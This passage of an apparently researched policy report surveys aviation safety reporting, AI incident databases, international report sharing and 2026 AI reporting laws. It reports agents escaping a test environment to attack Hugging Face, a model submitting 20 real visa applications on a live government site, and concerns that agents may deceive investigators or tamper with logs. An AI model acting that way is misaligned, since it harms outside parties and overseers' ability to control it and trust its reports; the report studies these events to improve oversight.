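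Most reports go no further than that first sorting. Less than 20% enter the database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*, a guide to the data. Linda Connell, then the system's director, gave InvestigateWest a similar figure years ago and said that funding had been flat since 1997. The share may well be lower now, because NASA expected about 126,000 reports a year, up from 106,000 in 2023, according to its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing with the White House budget office. Processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, or $24 per report.

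In the same filing, NASA expected 107,100 of the 126,000 reports, or 85%, to come from airlines, which collect reports from their own staff and forward them electronically. This complicates the usual explanation, which NASA also gives, that people trust the system because they report directly to NASA rather than to their employer or the regulator. An independent receiving body matters most to the people who file the other 18,900 reports, such as private pilots, who have no airline to report to.

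### What the promise covers

The reporter gets two kinds of protection, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. First, the FAA may not ask NASA who filed a report or use the report to punish anyone, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. Second, the FAA limits what it will do if it learns of the violation some other way, for example because a controller saw it on radar. It may still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if all of these are true:

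- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of any rule in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he knew or should have known about it.

| What the report describes | What happens to the reporter's name | Penalty if the FAA finds out another way |
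|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake, filed within 10 days | NASA returns it and keeps no copy | None, if the other conditions hold |
| Honest mistake, filed late | Same | Possible |
| Deliberate violation that is not a crime | Same | Possible |
| Accident | NASA passes it to the NTSB and the FAA | Possible |
| Crime | NASA passes it to the Justice Department and the FAA | Possible |

The returned strip is the pilot's proof of having met the deadline. NASA keeps no copy, so a pilot who loses the strip may have no other proof. The FAA can still record a violation, so a pilot can usually rely on the waiver only once in five years, and it offers little protection to someone who breaks rules frequently.

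The exclusions remove the cases where the public most wants someone held responsible. After a crash, the NTSB investigates and the FAA can punish. This division makes the promise politically tolerable, but it also means that the system's success is weak evidence about how to get people to admit their role in a disaster.

### Why the reports can't give an accident rate

Suppose pilots make 1,000 altitude errors in one year and report 20% of them, which gives 200 reports. The next year they make 800 errors, but a publicity campaign persuades them to report 30%, which gives 240 reports. Reports have risen by 20% even though errors have fallen by 20%, and someone with only the database couldn't tell that errors had fallen.

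The FAA advises against using the reports to measure trends or compare how common different problems are. Some people have never heard of the system, others report only what frightened them, and a pilot who broke a rule may play it down. Honest reporters also make mistakes, and even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data.

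NASA tried to fill the gap by surveying pilots about what they had seen, whether or not they had reported it. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) examined that survey, and General Aviation News (2009) reported that the survey's results could not be used to estimate rates or trends either. Many pilots seemed to have rounded their answers to convenient numbers, and the sample overrepresented pilots of wide-body jets.

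A count of incidents is more informative when analysts know what share of all incidents it includes, because they can then estimate the total. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems, through one main channel and at least ten others. No one has a comparable estimate for AI incidents.

### Evidence that the system makes flying safer

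NASA credits the system with contributing to several major changes, including equipment that warns pilots of a collision and the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks at critical stages of a flight. But NASA concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". Aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same 50 years, and no one can observe what would have happened in the United States without the system. When NASA invited public comments in 2025, it received 640, overwhelmingly in support, though people who comment on a reporting system are likely to be those who value it.

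The best evidence therefore comes from individual repairs, such as the fix to the mismatched charts, where someone can trace a report to a hazard and then to a correction. Most of these repairs are minor.

Reports also fail when nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* found that safety data had already shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and planes there. The FAA had not analyzed the data sufficiently, acted in time, or followed recommendations from local controllers. Unlike in 1974, when one airline's knowledge failed to reach another, the information was available to the agency that could move the helicopter route.

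Another case may be developing near New York. In August 2026 NASA's newsletter published a report from a controller who had watched a small plane cross the path of a jet landing at Teterboro. The controller wrote that controllers "have been screaming about this for years," but NASA could not change the approach.

### The railroads and eight other industries

NASA runs a similar system for American railroads, which also emphasizes confidentiality and has no enforcement power. Only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, according to Wei and Heim, and some left because they thought it ineffective. NASA expected the system to receive about 4,000 reports a year. At the same contract cost as the aviation system, that volume works out to about $750 per report.

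One likely reason is that the FAA's waiver covers any pilot who meets the conditions, whatever the employer thinks, while a railroad worker's protection depends on an agreement between the employer and the rail regulator. If a railroad's managers decline to sign, nobody who works there is protected. A voluntary scheme that AI companies could join or leave would have the same weakness.

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting systems in nine industries: aviation, railroads, nuclear power, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, workplace safety and health care. They found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability. Regulators usually run the mandatory systems, which concentrate on serious harm. Voluntary systems can pick up the near misses that mandatory rules leave out, and these are common. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody.

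Mandatory reporting has its own problems. When the rules for reporting car defects were vague, manufacturers denied that their defects were safety-related. Some states exempted companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, and companies then didn't report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the decryption key. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim cite, found that consumers filed 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches in states that closed this loophole, and that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report breaches to the state attorney general. Mandatory reporting is less admired than ASRS, but the measured evidence for it is better than any available for ASRS.

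The comparison is a limited guide to design. Wei and Heim chose industries that already had robust reporting, so they can describe what established systems have in common but not how often similar designs failed elsewhere. They did not weigh costs against benefits, and they are unsure whether the aviation model suits AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to disclose technical details. Their staff have almost no unions, whereas unions help run one of the FAA's other reporting programs. Harms from a general-purpose model also appear in many industries. Pesticide reporting may be a closer match, since reports come from farm workers, doctors, poison centers and state agencies.

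### Who could play the pilot's part

Filing a report protects a pilot against a possible license suspension. If he thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the FAA noticed his mistake and would suspend his license for 60 days, half an hour of paperwork saves him six days of suspension on average. He also benefits from getting the hazard fixed, because he and thousands of others will fly the same approach again, and pilots don't lose business when others learn to avoid it.

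An AI company, by contrast, can expect to lose more money by reporting than by staying silent. Suppose its engineers find in the logs that its model gave a customer dangerous advice, and they estimate a 1% chance that anyone outside will discover it. If discovery would lead to a lawsuit costing $10 million, silence costs the company $100,000 on average. If reporting raises the chance of a lawsuit to 20%, it costs $2 million on average. A promise to waive the regulator's fines would not change either figure, because both count only the cost of the lawsuit.

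Justin Philip Flores made much the same point in a comment on Accascina's article. He wrote that controllers can see an aircraft stray even if nobody files a report, but an AI oversight body that waits for companies to volunteer evidence has no similar way to spot incidents. He also doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity. Accascina called this a good point but replied that a common record would still be better than none.

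Accascina was writing about SAFE, an exchange the Linux Foundation has proposed for reports of AI failures, mainly security incidents. Participating organizations would be at its center, and governments could attend only as "non-controlling observers". He wants public institutions to help shape its categories and spread its lessons, and he proposes aviation's default of keeping reports confidential and publishing the lessons. That default would help companies outside the exchange, but it would not itself make a member send its first embarrassing report.

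Individuals fit the pilot's role better than companies do. An engineer at an AI company has a career to protect and may see a near miss that managers would rather ignore. A nurse whose hospital uses a faulty AI system fits the role even better, because staff at other hospitals rely on the same software. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* supports protection for whistleblowers and safe harbors for outside researchers who test models. Reports from any of these people would also give the company more reason to report, because its incidents would be more likely to be discovered. If the chance of discovery rises from 1% to 30%, staying silent costs the company $3 million on average, and it does better to report first.

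An AI engineer who reports an incident mainly needs protection from their employer, rather than from a regulator as a pilot does. Confidentiality is also harder to provide. Thousands of pilots fly into Dulles, so an unnamed report could be from any of them. But perhaps six people knew about a particular test of an unreleased model, and a manager who read the published report could guess which of them wrote it. The receiving body could wait until it had similar reports from several companies and publish them together, though some hazards might be too serious to leave unpublished that long.

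Outside researchers have less to fear from a manager than employees do, and they can often get their own evidence by reproducing a fault in a public model. But they can't see internal tests or what an AI agent did in a customer's account. The developer's logs may be the only record of those events, and if no employee reports them, the public depends on disclosure by a company that has good reasons to stay quiet.

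## Public and international AI incident databases

Three public collections gather AI incidents mainly from news stories and other published documents: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. They can include failures that neither the company nor its staff reported, but only if somebody has already made them public.

### Three collections and one red light

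Anyone can submit a news story or court filing to the AI Incident Database, and an editor decides whether it describes an AI incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) counted more than 750 incidents, based on over 3,000 documents. By September 21, 2026, the database's home page showed incident number 1,697 and report number 7,977. Entries are numbered in sequence, so the totals may be lower if editors have merged or removed some.

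AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. Its volunteers also work from public sources and accept suggestions from readers, but its scope is wider. An entry can cover a simple automated rule that involves no AI, or a public dispute over a system that has not yet harmed anyone.

The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of volunteers. It scans 150,000 news sources and collects more than a million stories a day, according to the OECD. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the software groups articles about the same event and labels each article an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The event gets whichever label is most common among its articles. A language model writes each event's title and summary and fills in details such as the country and the severity.

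Majority voting is a poor way to settle facts. Suppose a delivery robot hits a cyclist. Two newspapers report that day that nobody was hurt, and a third later reports that the cyclist broke a wrist. A majority vote would record no injury, even if both early stories copied the same police statement.

The collections also define "incident" differently. The AI Incident Database counts near misses, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The OECD calls these *hazards*, a term that covers anything that could plausibly lead to harm.

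| What the news reports | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car runs a red light and hits nobody | Incident | Hazard |
| The car hits a pedestrian | Incident | Incident |
| An engineer warns that the car may miss red lights | Issue | Hazard |

AIAAIC's editors could include all three as incidents or controversies. A researcher who downloaded only the "incidents" from the first two collections would find the harmless red-light case in only one of them. Adding hazards would also bring in the engineer's warning, which describes no event. Legal definitions also differ, so a public database could list an incident that the company involved had no duty to report.

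### One event, many articles

In the AI Incident Database, a *report* is a published account and an *incident* is the event it describes. For example, after a machine punctured a can of bear repellent at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, one news outlet reported in its headline that 54 workers needed treatment, and another that 24 went to the hospital. The editors filed both articles under one incident, so the accident counts once no matter how many outlets covered it.

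This works well for a single incident, like the can in the warehouse, but less well when the same model keeps making the same mistake. If ChatGPT harmed one in a million of its 900 million users each week, it would cause 900 incidents a week, too many for any team of volunteers to write up. That is more than half as many as the AI Incident Database has numbered in its history.

The editors handle this with *variants*, which are events with the same cause, a similar harm and the same AI system as a known incident. A thousand people who got the same bad advice could then appear under one entry. But editors have to know that the cause was the same, and news stories often don't include the cause. For example, two cars of the same model may both brake suddenly on a highway, one because of a shadow and the other because of a faulty sensor.

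Harm spread over many people raises a similar problem. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. A single entry hides the number of families, but a separate entry for each would swamp the rest of the database. It is also unclear when the incident began, because nobody has established when the authorities started using the faulty parts of the system. Recording both the number of events and the number of people harmed would solve the counting problem but would not settle the start date.

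Sometimes editors can't identify a particular victim. For example, YouTube's software allegedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election result. The videos may have damaged public trust without clearly injuring any individual viewer. The editors include such cases, but Paeth and colleagues consider them perhaps the hardest to analyze and compare.

Editors may also be unable to tell whether an AI system made a difference. In October 2024 a student stabbed three five-year-old boys in Zurich. According to the indictment, he used ChatGPT while planning the attack. The chat logs might show what ChatGPT told him, but not whether he would have attacked the boys without it. Paeth and colleagues expect some of this uncertainty to remain even where the law requires companies to report, because logs can be incomplete or lost.

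One of the database's classification schemes deals with this by marking each technical cause as known or merely potential, and keeping the passage from the article that supports it. This takes experts time, and by 2024 they had applied the scheme to 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) presented a tool that uses a language model to classify incidents faster, but the speed helps only if the tool also marks which classifications are guesses.

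### Matching reports by software

Each new article also has to be filed under the right incident, which editors have done by hand. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could find the match. The study used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents from an October 2024 copy of the database, leaving out warnings about harm that had not yet happened.

Their best method uses a small language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then ranks known incidents by how closely their lists match the new report's. The researchers trained the model on three-quarters of the reports and tested it on 475 others. They compared it with a standard keyword search, which can miss a match when one article uses "bear spray" and another uses "repellent".

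| Method | Right incident in top 3 | Right incident in top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 58.4% | 66.6% |
| Language model, titles only | 77.2% | 85.5% |
| Language model, titles and descriptions | 98.2% | 99.0% |

The best method left the right incident out of its top three suggestions for about nine of the 475 reports, and out of its top ten for about five. Its ranking scores imply that it put the right incident first about 95% of the time. An editor who looked at three suggestions would therefore almost always find the match. But if the software linked every report to its first suggestion without an editor, it would misfile about one in 20, or some 400 of the nearly 8,000 reports numbered so far.

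The top-three result may be slightly too high. When the researchers added training reports in the order they had arrived, the figure varied between 88% and 95%. It dropped at the third of five steps before recovering, so more data did not always help.

A more serious limitation is that every report in the test belonged to an incident already on the list, so the software never had to recognize a new one. In real use, the first report of each incident has nothing to match. With 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, about one report in five is a first report. The software always ranks some incident first, so an editor in a hurry might attach a report of a new failure to an old incident that merely sounds similar, such as an earlier crash involving the same type of car.

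The method also ignored tags and other structured information, which could help tell such crashes apart. Current language models could probably do better by comparing the date, place and cause in each account. They should also be able to return "no match", and researchers should test how often that result is correct.

### What the news leaves out

In August 2026 Australia's ABC reported on Rebecca Green, a patient whose doctor's AI note-taking system had falsely recorded that she took psychedelic mushrooms. The AI Incident Database added her case in September. It could do so only because she discovered the error and a journalist thought it worth a story. Many patients never read their doctors' notes, and editors would probably lose interest in wrong notes after running many similar stories.

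News coverage therefore favors failures that are visible, unusual and upsetting. It rarely includes near misses, which make up most incidents in some fields, as in the hospital reports that Wei and Heim cite. The OECD has chosen reputable outlets partly by their web traffic, so its software may also miss a failure covered only by a small newspaper in a poor country.

A rising count of incidents can mean that journalists have become more interested in AI or that editors have become better at searching. It can also include old events. In September 2026, editors of the AI Incident Database added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used a network of license-plate readers to follow his estranged wife, although local television had reported his arrest in October 2022. The same month they added a similar case from California, and one case may have led them to the other. A chart by date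 of entry would show both as new incidents in 2026. Charting by date of event would be more accurate, but the counts for the most recent years would always be too low until editors caught up.

OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* partly avoids the problem by measuring each subject's share of coverage. It sorts media reports into 14 themes and finds that some gained attention, some lost it, and others drew it intermittently. But shares can also mislead. Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 stories about AI failures one year, 100 of them about health care, and 3,000 the next year, 150 of them about health care. Health care's share has halved, from 10% to 5%, even though the number of stories about it has risen by half, and neither figure shows whether more patients were harmed.

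These collections are better evidence that a kind of failure can happen than of how often it happens, but they are still useful. For example, a hospital buying a note-taking system can read about Green's case and ask the seller how doctors check the notes.

### The OECD's common form

Collecting reports directly from the people involved could fill some of these gaps, and the OECD has designed a form for such reports. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, began with 88 possible items from four existing systems, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the systems and added 19 others. The OECD planned to let the public submit reports to its monitor in this format and hoped countries would adopt it for their own systems.

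Only seven of the 29 items are mandatory:

- a title
- a description
- how the AI system is related to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- the severity, from hazard to disaster
- the type of harm

The optional items include the date, the country, the name and version of the AI system, and the organization that developed or used it. They also cover how many people the incident affected, how independently the system acted, and how to reproduce the fault.

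A short list of mandatory fields makes sense, because a patient may not know which model her doctor's software runs on and might guess or give up if the form required an answer. But editors need the date, the place and the system to recognize duplicates. Two countries could each report the same failure and fill in every mandatory field without including anything that reliably connects the reports. The form could require these items but accept "unknown" as an answer, which would at least make people consider the question.

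Two mandatory items on the OECD's form, submitter information and supporting material, may deter the reporters who know most. The submitter information includes an email address and an affiliation, whereas NASA returns a pilot's identification strip and keeps no copy. Supporting material is easy to supply if a newspaper has covered the event, but an engineer who saw a near miss inside a company may have only a confidential log, and attaching it could reveal her identity and perhaps break her contract. The OECD's framework lets other bodies adapt the form, so a confidential channel could drop both requirements and have staff phone the reporter instead.

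People can also interpret the same form differently. Staff who classified harms for the AI Incident Database disagreed even after several rounds of improved definitions and examples. Countries may likewise disagree about whether an event is an "incident" or a "serious incident", particularly for harms such as discrimination, where judgments depend partly on local norms.

### Sharing between governments

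Governments have recently begun to discuss exchanging reports of this kind. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, OECD head Mathias Cormann said at a summit in February 2026 that incident reporting was part of the most critical safety infrastructure to build now. In September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asked governments for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents".

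Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made a more specific proposal on October 28 at a virtual meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he suggested that interested countries first agree on incident categories and on what information to share. They would then look for a secure way to exchange reports, and decide on a wider system only after seeing what worked.

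Wong wanted the pilot to include near misses and failures that users encounter, even if no law requires anyone to report them. He pointed out that most of what is known about the safety of the most advanced models comes from their developers. A bank or a ministry that uses a model may see failures that its developer never sees. If several governments collected such reports, they could also notice when a fault in one country had already appeared in another.

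Participation in the pilot would be voluntary, and exchanges would respect security and commercial secrets, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Finland and Norway said afterwards that experts from interested countries would continue the discussion, but they gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot. A small trial is still a sensible way to begin. If three countries exchanged 50 real reports, they would soon find out which questions on the form people misunderstand. Negotiating a perfect form among twenty countries first may take years.

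Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, signed a declaration in Paris on November 9. They committed themselves to sharing information and to early warning, and agreed on the value of aligning how they classify incidents, but promised only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The criticism is fair for incident reporting, because the declaration sets no deadline and names no office to receive reports, so a company could send nothing for a year and still argue that it had kept its word.

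Neither the United States nor China signed the September call or the Paris declaration. After a summit in September 2026, the US government separately announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

A channel between two rival governments is more useful for warning each other about incidents than for learning from them. Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing escapes its test environment and breaks into a Chinese power company's systems. Chinese officials might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack, and a quick message could explain what had happened and how to stop the agent. They would have good reason to doubt the message, so it would need technical details that their own engineers could check. A hospital using the same model in a third country would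 benefit little from the channel unless one of the governments passed the warning on.

### When the originator controls a report

Whether a government may pass on a warning often depends on who wrote it. American intelligence agencies mark some reports ORCON, short for "originator controlled". Recipients may read such a report but must ask the agency that wrote it before sending it to anyone else or using it in another document. Governments commonly apply a similar rule to secrets they receive from each other.

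The rule encourages agencies to share. A spy's report may contain a detail that only three people knew, so a careless reader could get the spy killed. An AI developer has less at stake but similar worries. If it reports a way around its model's safety rules, it will want to know that the report won't reach criminals or competitors before its engineers fix the fault.

Requiring the originating country's permission to pass on a report delays warnings. Suppose country A tells country B that a certain AI agent sometimes deletes patient records. B asks permission to tell country C, and A replies after two working days. C then asks permission to tell its hospitals, and A takes another two days to reply. The hospitals hear about the fault four working days after B did, although nobody objected to telling them.

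Originator control also makes reports harder to check. The engineer best able to test a claim may work in a country that isn't allowed to see it. If neither of two governments can name its source, both may believe they have confirmed a fault when they heard of it from the same developer. Fusion centers had a mild version of this problem, because each kept control of its own suspicious activity reports from police and nobody could confirm that the FBI had received them all.

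Originators could avoid much of the delay by deciding who may see each part of a report when they write it. The first part would name the product, describe the danger and list what users should switch off. Anyone could pass it on, and it is all the hospitals need. The second part, with the evidence and technical details, would stay restricted. Engineers need it to check the claim, so the originator should also name in advance a few laboratories in other countries that may see it.

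### One database or many

A single international database would make duplicates easier to find and let one team apply one counting rule. It would also be the best place to notice that ten countries had each reported the same fault once. But many governments would refuse to send it their most sensitive reports, and some privacy laws would forbid sending them. As with BlueLeaks, one break-in could expose everything. A dispute over who controlled the database could stop reporting everywhere at once.

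Linked databases avoid these problems because each country or industry keeps its own reports and decides what to release. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, favor a federated system of this kind, with mandatory reports from companies and voluntary reports from others, including ordinary citizens. Such databases are hard to make compatible, however. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) found that existing databases recorded different details and had no common set of categories. If the 22 countries and the European Commission at the October meeting each kept a different format, they would need up to 253 translation arrangements, one for each pair. With a common format, each would need one, for a total of 23.

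Even when two countries use a common format, they can't tell from the format alone whether they have recorded the same event. In computer security, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program addresses this problem by giving each publicly known software flaw its own number. Companies and governments keep their own files on a flaw but all use the same number for it, so they can tell when different descriptions refer to the same flaw.

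An AI incident reporting system could combine a small central index with separate databases. The index would hold only an incident's number, the date, the country, the AI system, and the office to contact for details. Hackers who stole it would learn little, and governments could join without giving up control of their reports. The index would have to accept provisional entries and let editors merge them later, since people reporting an AI failure often don't yet know its cause. An event like the Dutch benefits scandal is harder to number than a software flaw, so the index would need a rule for grouping repeated failures before it issued its first number.

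## Government reporting rules for advanced AI and the incidents of 2026

A public database can list an AI failure only after someone has made it public. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have tried to address this by requiring AI developers to report some failures to a government office. In 2026, AI agents that developers were testing broke into other companies' systems and filed forms on live government websites. The public mostly learned of these events from sources other than these reports.

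### What the three laws require

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report *critical safety incidents*. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of event that qualify:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
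- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk.

Under the law, "catastrophic" applies only to a single event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed.

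New York's legislators had planned to count only events with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but they adopted California's definition in the final RAISE Act. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes DIGIT, the state agency that will monitor incidents and enforce the law.

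The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. One covers *high-risk* systems, such as software that sorts emergency patients. The system's supplier must report any *serious incident*, which means a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The supplier has two days to report an infrastructure disruption, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report anything else. The deadline for infrastructure may be shorter because a failing power grid can still be getting worse when the report arrives.

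The other EU duty requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines for these reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most capable general-purpose models |
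|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Authority in the country where it happened | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2, 10 or 15 days | Without undue delay |
| Secrecy | Exempt from public-records requests | State records law and its exemptions | Officials must protect trade secrets | Officials must protect trade secrets |
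| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Each country decides | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California adds a 24-hour deadline if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. That report goes to whichever authority can help, such as the police. A developer with $10 billion in revenue risks a $300 million fine in Europe for hiding an incident, but a $1 million fine in California.

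The EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The reporting deadlines for high-risk systems were due to take effect the same month, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for these systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028. Suppliers therefore need to check which date applies to their product.

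### The breach of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Matias and Zhang attribute the breach to a security test that OpenAI's researchers ran without sufficient safeguards.

According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. This is consistent with the state's definition, since nobody appears to have been hurt and nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. The deception clause would apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself and made a catastrophe materially more likely. Even if New York's RAISE Act had been in force, it probably would not have required a report either, because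 New York copied California's definition. The act's shorter deadline applies only to incidents that meet that definition.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the law may not have required it to. The AI Act exempts research and testing that a developer does before putting a model on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Even when a developer notifies the authorities, others may not learn from the event. GovAI points out that EU rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. A voluntary, limited investigation of the breach produced concrete lessons but left important questions open.

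Publicity did more to uncover incidents. After the breach became known, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, according to Matias and Zhang. Constantin (2026) adds in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that companies often disclosed these incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. A prompt report might have led the other companies to check their own logs sooner.

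Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the failures came from faulty test environments, not from these models outsmarting the people in charge of them, and that cybersecurity standards that are years old would have prevented them. If so, the companies did not need a reporting system to learn how to build a secure test environment. But reports would still have shown that several companies were making the same mistake, a pattern none of them could see from its own tests.

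### Twenty visa applications

In October, Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the company had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. Officials quoted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) said that the department processed none of the applications and that the model had not hacked the department's systems.

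The applications did almost no harm, so they would be well below California's threshold. They are still informative because a model repeatedly acted outside its test, and its developer did not notice until late September, more than four months after the first application. Anthropic told the State Department on October 8.

Hoefer observes that such cases can involve several delays, since a company may be slow to discover an event as well as slow to report it. The laws set a deadline only for reporting. Suppose two developers each have an incident on March 1. One finds it the next day and takes the full 15 days to report it. The other checks its logs twice a year, finds it on September 1 and reports it on September 2. Both meet California's deadline, and the second looks more prompt, although its report arrives almost six months later. A law could discourage late discovery by requiring developers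 to monitor their agents, or to report the date of the event as well as the date of discovery.

### The October guidance

On October 16, 2026, three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which recommends ten voluntary practices to companies that train or test advanced AI agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes that the document emphasizes unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the practices the government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments in which developers test models.

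The guidance defines a *control incident* as an event in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. The rules may be explicit or implicit, and the event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A *control near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, if an agent in a test emails a stranger to ask for a password, that is a control incident. If an engineer notices just before the test that someone has left the agent connected to the internet, that is probably a near miss.

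As Hoefer says, this definition fits the visa applications because a model moved from a practice form to a live one without being hacked. It also covers much more than California's law, since an incident can count even if nobody is hurt.

An event does not count as a control incident if the agent was mainly following an attacker's instructions, such as a command hidden in a web page. Engineers would fix the two problems differently, but a developer may need days to find out which one it has, so it should send the first report before it knows.

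The agencies do not describe "control incident" consistently. In a press release about the guidance, NSA (2026) wrote that control incidents have "real-world impacts", although the guidance includes events that never leave the company. A developer that read only the press release might decide not to report an agent that escaped from its test environment but affected nothing outside the company. The agencies also ask each developer to score the severity of its incidents but leave a common approach to scoring for future work, so for now one company may rate an incident severe that another would rate minor.

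Developers should also preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, look for the root cause and strengthen their controls before letting the agent resume. Their logs should resist tampering, because an agent that can break out of a test environment may also be able to edit the record of its escape. Developers can't rely on the agent's own account either. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for results, can give it an incentive to mislead investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimize the problem.

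The last three practices cover telling affected parties, the government and the public about an incident. Under the guidance, developers would report both incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the guidance leaves victims exposed. The guidance recommends that developers work with affected parties and give outsiders a way to contact them. But all of this is voluntary, so a company that finds somebody else's agent in its network still depends on the goodwill of that agent's developer.

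### The White House task force

The visa applications also prompted the first action of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump set up in the autumn of 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. On October 9 its leaders said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", and that doing so was "not optional". They did not say which incidents they meant, or what would happen to a company that failed to disclose one.

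Taken literally, the demand would cover every wrong answer that hurt someone's business. After the false alarm at the Illinois water utility, a DHS official similarly said that his department wanted to hear every suspicion. The task force would need a threshold before it could expect useful reports.

*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the task force adopted its charter on October 15. This started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for the task force to settle how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is responsible for building a system through which developers would give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

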